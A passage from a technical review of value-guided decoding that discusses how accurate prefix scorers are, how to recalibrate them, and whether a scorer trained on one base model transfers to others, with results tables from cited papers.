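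| Training examples | Squared error | Reward of guided responses |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.852 | 0.287 |
| 64,000 | 0.811 | 0.355 |
| 96,000 | 0.676 | 0.411 |

More data lowered the error and raised the reward, so accuracy on partial answers seems to matter for guidance. But the relationship is loose, since the second increase in data cut the error three times as much as the first but raised the reward slightly less. The errors also include noise from the ten-completion averages and are pooled across all positions. Without the variance of the true values, they don't show how well any of the scorers distinguished between partial answers.

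The checks in Mudgal and colleagues' work on controlled decoding are less informative about early prefixes because they used complete responses, which left nothing to predict. In the preference test described earlier, the reward model scored the same finished texts, so its eight-point lead (71% against 63%) shows how poorly both scorers reproduced the reward model's judgements even at the end of a response, the easiest position. Mudgal and colleagues call a good result on this test necessary but not sufficient.

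The length test, in which CD-FUDGE's predictions were noisier than CD-Q's, has the same limitation. The scorer reads complete responses, whose length is already fixed. Predicting the final length from the first 20 tokens would test how well the scorer predicts from an early prefix.

### Scorers that barely beat chance

Guidance needs a scorer that can tell whether a solution's chances have risen or fallen, and the ordinary value networks that Wang and colleagues tested were right about this only 51% of the time. Noise in the sampled completions that served as the reference is one possible excuse, since many true changes are too small to measure. But when Wang and colleagues kept only the changes that were larger than their estimated noise, accuracy was still about 51%. (The filter is a weak one. If it uses one standard error, pure noise would pass it about a third of the time.)

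They did somewhat better by changing how the network represents values. By Bayes' rule, adding token z to prefix s changes the log-odds of success by

log(P(z | s, success) / P(z | s, failure)).

If a token is 1.5 times as common after s in successful responses as in failed ones, it raises the success probability from 0.5 to 0.6. Wang and colleagues therefore had the network output one number per position, summed them, and converted the total from log-odds to a probability. The training labels were still the final rewards. With the same loss, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 52.7%, and on the filtered changes from 51.1% to 53.9%. The improvement is probably real, but the network still predicted the wrong direction nearly half the time.

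Small probes on the base model's own activations have done a little better at comparing candidates. Yang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict which candidates were better than average for their prefix, then tested them on pairs whose estimated success rates differed by at least 8 points. The best probe for each type of activation ranked 57% to 59% of these pairs correctly for Qwen3-1.7B, and up to 62% for two larger models. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the best of many configurations tested on the same data. However, noise in the estimated success rates lowers the measured accuracy, since some candidates counted as better were not.

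The base model's own probabilities were right only 50.9% of the time on the same Qwen3-1.7B pairs. They barely indicate which of its plausible tokens leads to a correct answer, so even a weak scorer can add information. When a probe chose the token at up to 64 uncertain positions in a solution, the success rate rose from 50.2% to 54.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.3 points for the gain.

### Recalibrating a trained scorer

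*Recalibration* adjusts a trained scorer's outputs to match outcomes on held-out data. To build their recalibration data, Park and colleagues generated eight solutions to each of 500 maths problems, then eight completions from every step of each solution. The Qwen process reward model's scores were far higher than the completions' success rates, especially for weak base models and hard problems. One likely reason is that a process reward model's input doesn't identify which model will finish the solution.

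The simple remedies apply one fixed function to every score:

- *Temperature scaling* divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to a probability.
- *Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases.
- *Histogram binning* replaces each score with the average success rate of its bin.

These methods work when the scorer is wrong by a similar amount everywhere. They helped with weak base models but mostly failed on problems harder than those in the calibration data. Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned the scorer to predict three quantiles of the success rate. For the 10% quantile, the loss weights an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the scorer learns to predict a value that the observed rate exceeds about 90% of the time. Unlike a fixed function, the fine-tuned network can account for the topic and the position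 of the step.

The table gives results for the middle quantile on MATH500, a 500-problem set, and on 60 harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| Base model and test | Success rate | Brier score, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 22.6% | 0.241 → 0.069 | 0.279 → 0.094 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 79.9% | 0.101 → 0.082 | 0.098 → 0.086 |
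| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1% | 0.414 → 0.069 | 0.508 → 0.069 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AIME | 0.4% | 0.194 → 0.003 | 0.236 → 0.004 |

The ECE in the last row is the least meaningful result, even though it looks the best. The model almost never solves these problems, so a scorer that always output 0 would also have an ECE of about 0.004.

The outer quantiles have a different problem, because they describe a noisy average of eight completions rather than the true value. If a prefix has a true value of exactly 0.5, the 10% quantile of that average is 0.25, so even a perfect quantile predictor would predict a wide range when the value is certain.

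Later work has mostly refined the quantile approach. When a network predicts several quantiles separately, the 10% quantile can exceed the 50% quantile. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) prevents this by learning a single function that can only increase from one quantile to the next. It reports lower Brier scores and ECE than quantile regression for well-specified process reward models. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) trained scorers on 80% of its data and recalibrated them on the rest. The three simple methods again trailed quantile regression on most measures, and the paper's own Bayesian method was best on every measure.

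Better calibration is most useful for decisions that depend on the actual probability, such as how many answers to sample. If each sample is correct with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one correct answer requires log(0.01)/log(1 − p) samples, or 7 at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1. With the original, overconfident scores, Park and colleagues' program stopped after about one sample per problem, and Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on MATH500 was 22.8%. Recalibrating the scores raised accuracy to 46.2%, close to the 47.6% from always taking 64 samples, with 64% as many samples.

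Recalibration helps much less with choosing between tokens. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two candidates, though isotonic regression can turn small differences into ties or steps. Histogram binning can reverse the order only if a higher bin has a lower success rate, and it gives all candidates in a bin the same score. Fine-tuning can change the order, but Park and colleagues went back to the original scores to rank the sampled answers.

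Adjusting the guidance weight by position might help more. A developer could take pairs of candidates at a given stage of the response and regress their true differences in value on the predicted ones. A slope of 0.5 would mean that the scorer exaggerates differences twofold at that stage, so the guidance weight there should be halved. Venkatraman and colleagues propose something similar for training with a critic, with a separate measure of trust for each range of token positions. They expect a Sudoku critic to deserve more trust late in a response, when it only has to check a nearly full grid. Narrow ranges would contain few examples, though, so the estimates of trust would be noisy.

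### Predicting a coding agent's success from part of a run

In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested scorers on much longer texts, using coding agents' attempts to fix 500 real software bugs. They cut off the attempts after 20, 40, 60 or 80 steps, where a step is one action and its result. A scorer then chose among eight unfinished attempts, the agent completed the chosen one, and tests checked the fix.

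The paper that introduces Contextual Early Reward (CER) compares it with an existing critic trained with temporal-difference targets, much like a prefix scorer. In CER, a language model writes a list of criteria for the task and marks each attempt against it. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed by two agents, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen 3.6 27B.

| Steps seen | Nemotron, critic | Nemotron, CER | Qwen, critic | Qwen, CER |
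|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 68.6 |
| 40 | 58.4 | 65.2 | 64.0 | 70.2 |
| 60 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 63.4 | 71.4 |
| 80 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 71.0 |

Choosing at random would have fixed 58.6% with Nemotron and 64.5% with Qwen, so the critic was of little or no use at any cut-off. It may have failed less because it had to predict early than because it was trained on other agents' runs.

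CER was useful after only 20 steps, and later cut-offs, up to 60 steps, gave better results. Better prediction isn't the only reason. Every 20 steps, CER picks the most promising attempts and has the agent continue from those, so a later cut-off allows more rounds of selection. Many attempts had also finished by step 60, when all the candidates were still unfinished for 188 of the 500 bugs with Nemotron and only 17 with Qwen.

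The result at 20 steps is the most convincing, since most attempts were still in progress. On the 453 bugs for which every Nemotron attempt was unfinished, CER's choices succeeded 62.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a reward model that read complete attempts. Yao and colleagues explain that agents correct small mistakes but rarely abandon a wrong theory of the bug's cause. If so, the outcome is largely settled early, and labels on early prefixes are less noisy than in a task where luck can affect the outcome until the end.

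Yao and colleagues did not report how accurate the scores were, explaining that one completed attempt is only a single random sample of a prefix's value. Single outcomes can't be used to measure a scorer's absolute error, but they can be used to compare two scorers. The noise in the outcomes adds the same amount to each scorer's expected squared error, so it cancels in the difference. A few thousand prefixes with one outcome each could therefore show which scorer is better.

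Measuring accuracy against single outcomes understates it. In a related experiment, criteria-based scores after 40 steps served as rewards for training an agent. These scores agreed with the final test results on 60.9% of pairs of attempts whose results differed. Even a perfect scorer would get less than 100%. When exactly one of two attempts with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 succeeds, it is the 0.6 attempt only 69% of the time.

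## Using a scorer with a different base model

Developers replace base models often, and training a new prefix scorer each time means sampling and scoring new responses. Reusing the old scorer would avoid that work, but its scores predict how the old model would have finished each prefix. Hariri and colleagues make this dependence on the model explicit by defining a prefix's value only for a named policy that completes it.

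### Why a moved scorer can mislead

Suppose two candidate tokens lead to different solutions of a maths problem. Token A starts a short but difficult derivation, and token B starts a long case-by-case check. A strong model usually completes the derivation, while a weak one fails to finish it.

| Chance of success after | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Token A (derivation) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
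| Token B (separate cases) | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If the strong model chooses each token half the time, it solves the problem 80% of the time without guidance. Guidance from the weak model's scorer with λ = 5 makes it choose A only 18% of the time and lowers its success rate to 74%, even though the scorer predicts the weak model perfectly. Guidance from the strong model's own values would raise the rate to 85%.

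The difference between two models' values has a simple limit. Let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities that the two models finish prefix s with completion y. The *total variation distance* between them is

d(s) = ½ × sum over y of |P(y) − Q(y)|.

It is 0 when the models finish s in the same way and 1 when they have no completion in common. The values differ by

V_P(s) − V_Q(s) = sum over y of (P(y) − Q(y)) × r(y).

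Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the positive differences P(y) − Q(y) add up to d(s) and the negative ones to −d(s). If rewards lie between 0 and R, the sum is largest when every completion that P favours earns R and every other completion earns 0. That gives R × d(s). Swapping the models gives the same limit in the other direction, so

|V_P(s) − V_Q(s)| ≤ R × d(s).

Early in a response, this bound rules out very little. For example, two models might be identical except that one has a 1% chance at each step of writing a token the other never uses, such as a curly quotation mark. Over 300 tokens, d reaches 0.95, so the bound allows almost any difference in value. If the reward ignores quotation marks, the true difference may be zero.

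A finished response has no text left to write, so d is 0 and the value equals the reward, whichever model wrote it. Reward models that score finished responses therefore transfer between models fairly easily. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes one for programs. Using it to choose the best of eight programs raised success on contest problems from 18.4% to 25.1% for a DeepSeek model and from 15.9% to 21.8% for a Llama model, although its developers had worked mainly with Qwen models.

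### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Guidance under the exponential rule depends only on the differences between candidates' values. If the weak model's values were 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, and the strong model's were 0.5 and 0.8, the weak model's scorer would guide the strong model exactly as the strong model's own values would. A better model often succeeds more after every candidate, and the part of that increase shared by all candidates doesn't affect the guidance. But the bound applies to each candidate separately, so the gap between A and B can change by as much as R × (d(sA) + d(sB)).

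A moved scorer helps exactly when the new model's value rises, on average, over the course of a guided response. The changes in value from one prefix to the next add up to the final reward minus the prompt's value, because the intermediate values cancel. The prompt's value is the average reward without guidance, so the average total change is the gain from guidance. The scorer can therefore be badly wrong about the values themselves and still help, as long as the tokens it favours tend to raise the new model's value.

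Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, prove a version of this condition for agents, which act in several turns. They also tested the extreme case of a judge with no training on the generating model's outcomes. At every turn, one language model proposed four or eight actions and another, used without further training, picked one. Success on computer-terminal tasks improved by 5–10%. But working alone, the judges solved about 82% and 88% of the tasks, against 47% and 73% for the models they were helping, so some of the improvement may come from the judges' greater skill.

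### What "transfer" can mean

A small scorer can guide a larger model whose texts it learned from. Han and colleagues' scorers for Llama-2 7B and GPT-3.5 support this, as do the small scorers that Zhou and colleagues used with 70-billion-parameter models. In *KARL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter scorer learned from a search agent's outputs and then steered that agent. These results show that a scorer can be small, but they involve no change of base model.

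Another claim is that a scorer still works with a model whose texts it has never seen. The last claim is that a scorer still works after developers fine-tune the model it learned from. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal even though its name and size stay the same, so it is not necessarily a milder change than switching models.

### Larger and smaller models from the same family

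Mudgal and colleagues trained their CD-Q scorer for PaLM 2-XXS and then used it, unchanged, with two other PaLM 2 models. They wanted to know how often a company would have to retrain a scorer as its base model changes. The scorer made PaLM 2-S write longer responses, and it made PaLM 2-XS more helpful and harmless. In both cases, it matched best-of-K at equal KL divergence.

Best-of-K is a demanding baseline, but it applies the reward model to complete responses and involves no prefix values, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the scorer lost when moved to a new base model. The natural comparison would be a scorer retrained on the new model's texts, which Mudgal and colleagues don't report. On its original model, the scorer fell short of best-of-K for helpfulness. It is unlikely to have become more accurate by moving, so the tie on PaLM 2-XS probably reflects some other difference between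 the two tests.

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* tests its method, IVR, in a similar way. A 1-billion-parameter scorer was trained on responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, then used to guide that model and two others on general instructions. The figures are average rewards.

| Model guided | Unguided | Guided | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | −7.71 | 3.78 | 11.49 |
| Llama 3B (source of the training texts) | 1.56 | 13.34 | 11.78 |
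| Llama 8B | 7.67 | 20.42 | 12.75 |

The scorer clearly helped all three models. With it, the 1B model outperformed the unguided 3B model, and the 3B model outperformed the unguided 8B model. Although the gains were nearly equal, the table doesn't rule out a loss from moving the scorer to a different base model. For example, if a scorer trained for the 8B model would have gained 20 points, the moved scorer lost more than a third of the possible improvement.

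The setting was also favourable. All three models belong to the Llama 3 series, so they probably finish many prefixes in similar ways. The program also used the scorer to choose among blocks of text instead of reweighting single tokens. Choosing a block depends only on how the blocks rank, and two blocks usually differ more in value than two tokens do, so a moderate error is less likely to reverse their order.

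### Keeping a scorer after fine-tuning

Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, and fine-tuning on it reaches the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective. Fine-tuning then multiplies the probability of successful responses relative to failed ones by exp(1/η), so the odds of success at every prefix rise by the same factor. If the factor is 4, success probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.5, 0.8 and 0.94. Their order is unchanged, so the old scorer still ranks the tokens correctly, although the gap between the best two shrinks from 0.3 to 0.14.

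With graded rewards, however, fine-tuning can reverse which branch has the higher expected reward. In the earlier tree, whose right branch only rarely earns a reward of 1, the original model's expected reward is 0.10 on the left and 0.05 on the right. Ideal fine-tuning at η = 0.1 raises the right branch's expected reward to 0.999, but a scorer trained before fine-tuning would steer the model away from that branch.

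Mudgal and colleagues applied their helpfulness scorer to a version of PaLM 2-XXS that they had fine-tuned with DPO. At a total KL divergence of about 5, half from DPO and half from the scorer, the combination with 8 candidates per block did at least as well as the original model with 32. The scorer therefore still helped after the model had changed substantially.

But this experiment barely tested the scorer's ability to predict from early prefixes. Mudgal and colleagues' formula for bounding the divergence gives about 1.2 for each choice among 8 blocks and 2.5 for each choice among 32. Totals of 2.5 and 5 therefore imply only about two choices per response, and the second would often involve finished replies, for which the value no longer depends on the model. With four candidates, the scorer also performed only about as well as generating four complete responses from the DPO model and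 keeping the one with the highest reward.

The safety experiment in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* is more informative because it includes the missing comparison. The paper trained one scorer on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which usually refuses harmful requests, and another on responses from an "uncensored" variant. It then paired each scorer with each model and measured how often the responses to jailbreak prompts were safe.

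| Model guided | No scorer | Scorer from the aligned model | Scorer from the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 92.87% | 96.14% | 97.48% |
| Uncensored | 65.27% | 81.04% | 86.17% |

On the aligned model, the scorer moved from a different base model did 1.3 points better than the matched one, but on the uncensored model it did about five points worse. The test had only 200 prompts, so the 1.3-point difference means little, and even the five-point difference is uncertain.

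Still, the scorer trained on the uncensored model's responses did better both times, so its training texts may have mattered more than whether the scorer matched the model it guided. The paper suggests that these responses were more varied. They may also have helped because more of them were unsafe, about 35% compared with 7% for the aligned model. A scorer can't learn much about unsafe prefixes from texts that rarely contain them.

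Reinforcement learning changes the model repeatedly, so developers seldom use the same scorer for long. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trains a new scorer in every round and penalises the agent for moving far from the previous round's policy, because the scorer can lose accuracy as the agent changes.

### Tests across model families

Most tests across model families use process reward models, some of which closely resemble prefix scorers. Math-Shepherd, for example, was trained on the success rates of rollouts. Others were trained to predict whether each step is *correct*. Correctness depends less on which model will finish the solution, but it is also a weaker predictor of whether that model can finish it.

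Park and colleagues used one process reward model, built on Qwen, with six generating models. It overestimated success more for the two Llama-3 models than for the two Qwen-2.5 models on MATH500, but less on the harder AIME problems, so the overestimates were not consistently smaller for generators from its own family. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for a single answer, for the best of 64 complete answers, and for a search that uses the scores to select partial solutions after every step.

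| Generating model | Single answer | Best of 64 | Search by steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.8% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 70.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |

The search helped both ordinary Llama models, so scores for partial solutions can be useful in another family. It did worse than best-of-64 only for the two R1 models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. One of these is itself a Qwen model. A change in the *style* of the text seems to have hurt the scores more than a change of family. (The search also imposed its own way of dividing a solution into steps, which may suit long reasoning badly.)

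In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used several process reward models to guide searches with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and concluded that these scorers generalise poorly to other models. With Llama, search guided by Math-Shepherd or the RLHFlow scorers was sometimes worse than a majority vote, but the Skywork and Qwen scorers guided it well. The Qwen scorers had been trained on texts by Qwen models, and the Skywork scorers on texts by Qwen models and a fine-tuned Llama-2. The RLHFlow scorers had started from the same Llama-3.1-8B network they were guiding, but this evidently wasn't enough to make them good guides.

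A scorer can also pick up biases from its training texts. One RLHFlow scorer was trained on Mistral solutions averaging 237 tokens, and another on DeepSeek solutions averaging 333. In one case Liu, Gao and colleagues examined, the Mistral-trained scorer gave high scores to short responses and led the search to wrong answers.

Model family also does not predict the results in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025). For every generating model, picking the complete answer that a Qwen-based scorer rated highest was worse than a majority vote. The shortfall was 1.8 points for Mistral-7B, 2.5 and 3.3 for two Qwen models, and 5.8 and 9.1 for two DeepSeek models.

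### One small model's values for three sizes

The study closest to the opening example is *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025). They had DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters write the openings of solutions, but only the 1.5B model finished them. They trained a scorer on the outcomes, so it learned the 1.5B model's values even for openings that larger models wrote. They then used the scorer to guide three of the models on four mathematics competitions.

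| Model guided | Samples per problem | Majority vote | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

The gain was about 6 points for the 1.5B and 7B models but only 1.4 for the 14B model. On AIME 2025, guidance lowered the 14B model's score from 67.0% to 59.6%. A likely cause is that the 14B model can finish solutions that the 1.5B model can't. Wang, Zhou and colleagues removed every problem on which all 56 of the small model's completions failed, and the two models' values would differ most on those problems. Unfamiliar text is an unlikely cause, because the training set contained openings by the 14B model. The 14B model also had fewer samples, which may account for part of the decline.

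They also guided the 1.5B model with two process reward models trained on other models' texts. It scored 41.6% and 40.2% with these, compared with 45.7% with the matched scorer. This doesn't show that matching caused the difference, since the three scorers also differ in size, labels and the length of their training texts.

Work on coding agents comes closer to a controlled comparison, although its critic models write advice instead of assigning scores. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter critic trained only on runs by a model called CWM helped two Qwen agents fix more software bugs, raising their success rates by 3.6 and 2.6 percentage points. The larger agent did better with a critic trained only on Qwen runs. Training on both sources gave an average gain of 5.1 points.

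The benefit can vary widely with the task. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trained critics on how a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model continued after receiving their advice, then used them with three new models. Accuracy on multi-step questions rose by 9 to 13 points when the prompt included the relevant passages, but by 1 to 6 points when the models had to search Wikipedia.

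A scorer could take the model as an input instead of using one set of values for every model. *V₀* (2026) takes a list of earlier prompts and the model's results on them, and predicts the model's success on a new prompt. It was trained on hundreds of model checkpoints. So far it predicts values only for prompts, so it can't guide decoding by itself, because a prompt's value is the same for all candidate tokens.

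### Transfer Q⋆: borrowing an aligned model's completions

A mismatch between models can also be deliberate. The expected values of an ordinary base model ignore later guidance, so Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, estimate values from the completions of a model that someone has already aligned, for example with DPO. For each candidate token, their method, Transfer Q⋆, works as follows:

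1. Append the token to the prefix.
2. Let the aligned model finish the response.
3. Score the result with the reward model.
4. Reweight the token's probability with the exponential rule, using this reward as its value.

The method doesn't require training a scorer, but it is slow. With 10 candidates per step and one completion per candidate, a 300-token response takes roughly 450,000 sampled tokens. A single completion also gives a very noisy estimate.

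In the theory, the aligned model is the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective with temperature β, so it scores at least as high on that objective as ρ\*, the policy with the highest possible average reward. Its average reward is therefore at most β × KL(ρ\*‖p) below the maximum, where p is the original model. If the original model succeeds half the time and β = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. But if only one 300-token response earns the maximum, and p gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.5, the limit is about 21, which is uninformative because a reward between 0 and 1 can't fall short by more than 1.

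The aligned model may have learned a reward, r_BL, that differs from the reward the developer wants, r. In that case, Chakraborty and colleagues weight each completion in proportion to exp((r − r_BL)/β). As with soft values, a few completions can dominate the estimate. The weights also need a normalising constant that differs between candidates, and estimating it well takes many completions.

The formula reweights the *aligned* model's token probabilities, although the method's name suggests that one model's values guide another. When the rewards match, the method is ordinary expected-value guidance with the aligned model as the base model, so the values are for the same model that generates the text. The method therefore provides little evidence that one model's values can guide another.

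GPT-4 judged Transfer Q⋆'s responses at least as good as those from controlled decoding on 65% to 67% of prompts. However, this figure counts ties in favour of Transfer Q⋆, and the version of controlled decoding tested was an approximation without a trained scorer. The comparison with the DPO model alone is more useful because it shows what the guidance added. Transfer Q⋆ won or tied against that model on 70% to 77% of prompts.

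### When the models divide text differently

A scorer for another model family may also have a different *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens. Models refer to tokens by number, and the same number can stand for unrelated pieces of text in different tokenizers. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that 45% to 55% of the tokens in the tokenizer of LLaDA, a language model that doesn't write from left to right, had no match in those of Qwen3 and Llama 3.

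The usual remedy is to convert the prefix and candidate back into text and retokenize that text with the scorer's tokenizer. This works well for complete responses but less well in the middle of a word. Suppose the base model generates "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while the scorer's vocabulary has a single token for the whole word. In the scorer's training texts, the separate token "un" appeared only in other words. When "un" is the candidate, the scorer therefore predicts what happens after those words, and its score for "unhappy" becomes reliable only once "happy" is added. Some tokens also contain only part of a character and can't be converted into text.

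Retokenizing the text for the scorer also takes more computation. A vocabulary-wide scorer no longer works directly, because its outputs refer to its own tokens. A per-candidate scorer still works, but *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, describes this kind of guidance as slow even without retokenization. A new candidate can also change how the preceding characters divide into tokens, so the program has to discard some stored representations. If it reprocesses three tokens per candidate instead of one, a 300-token response with 20 candidates per step requires processing 18,000 scorer tokens instead of 6,000.

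Scoring whole blocks avoids most of these problems. With eight candidates per block of 32 tokens, the scorer reads about 2,400 tokens for the same response, and the program can end blocks at spaces or line breaks. Process reward models usually score steps that end at line breaks, which is one reason they are easy to test across model families. In the search by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, blocks were 4,096 tokens long and scoring took far less than 1% of the compute used for generation.

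A developer who needs token-by-token guidance could instead give the scorer the new base model's vocabulary. *Memory Decoder* (2025) did this with a small network that supplies specialist knowledge to a language model. It replaced only the input and output layers of a network built for Qwen2.5, retrained the network with 10% of the original training budget, and used it successfully with Llama models. The change might be even simpler for a prefix scorer, which doesn't need an output layer that predicts tokens. If the scorer were retrained on rollouts from the new base model, it would also learn that model's value function.
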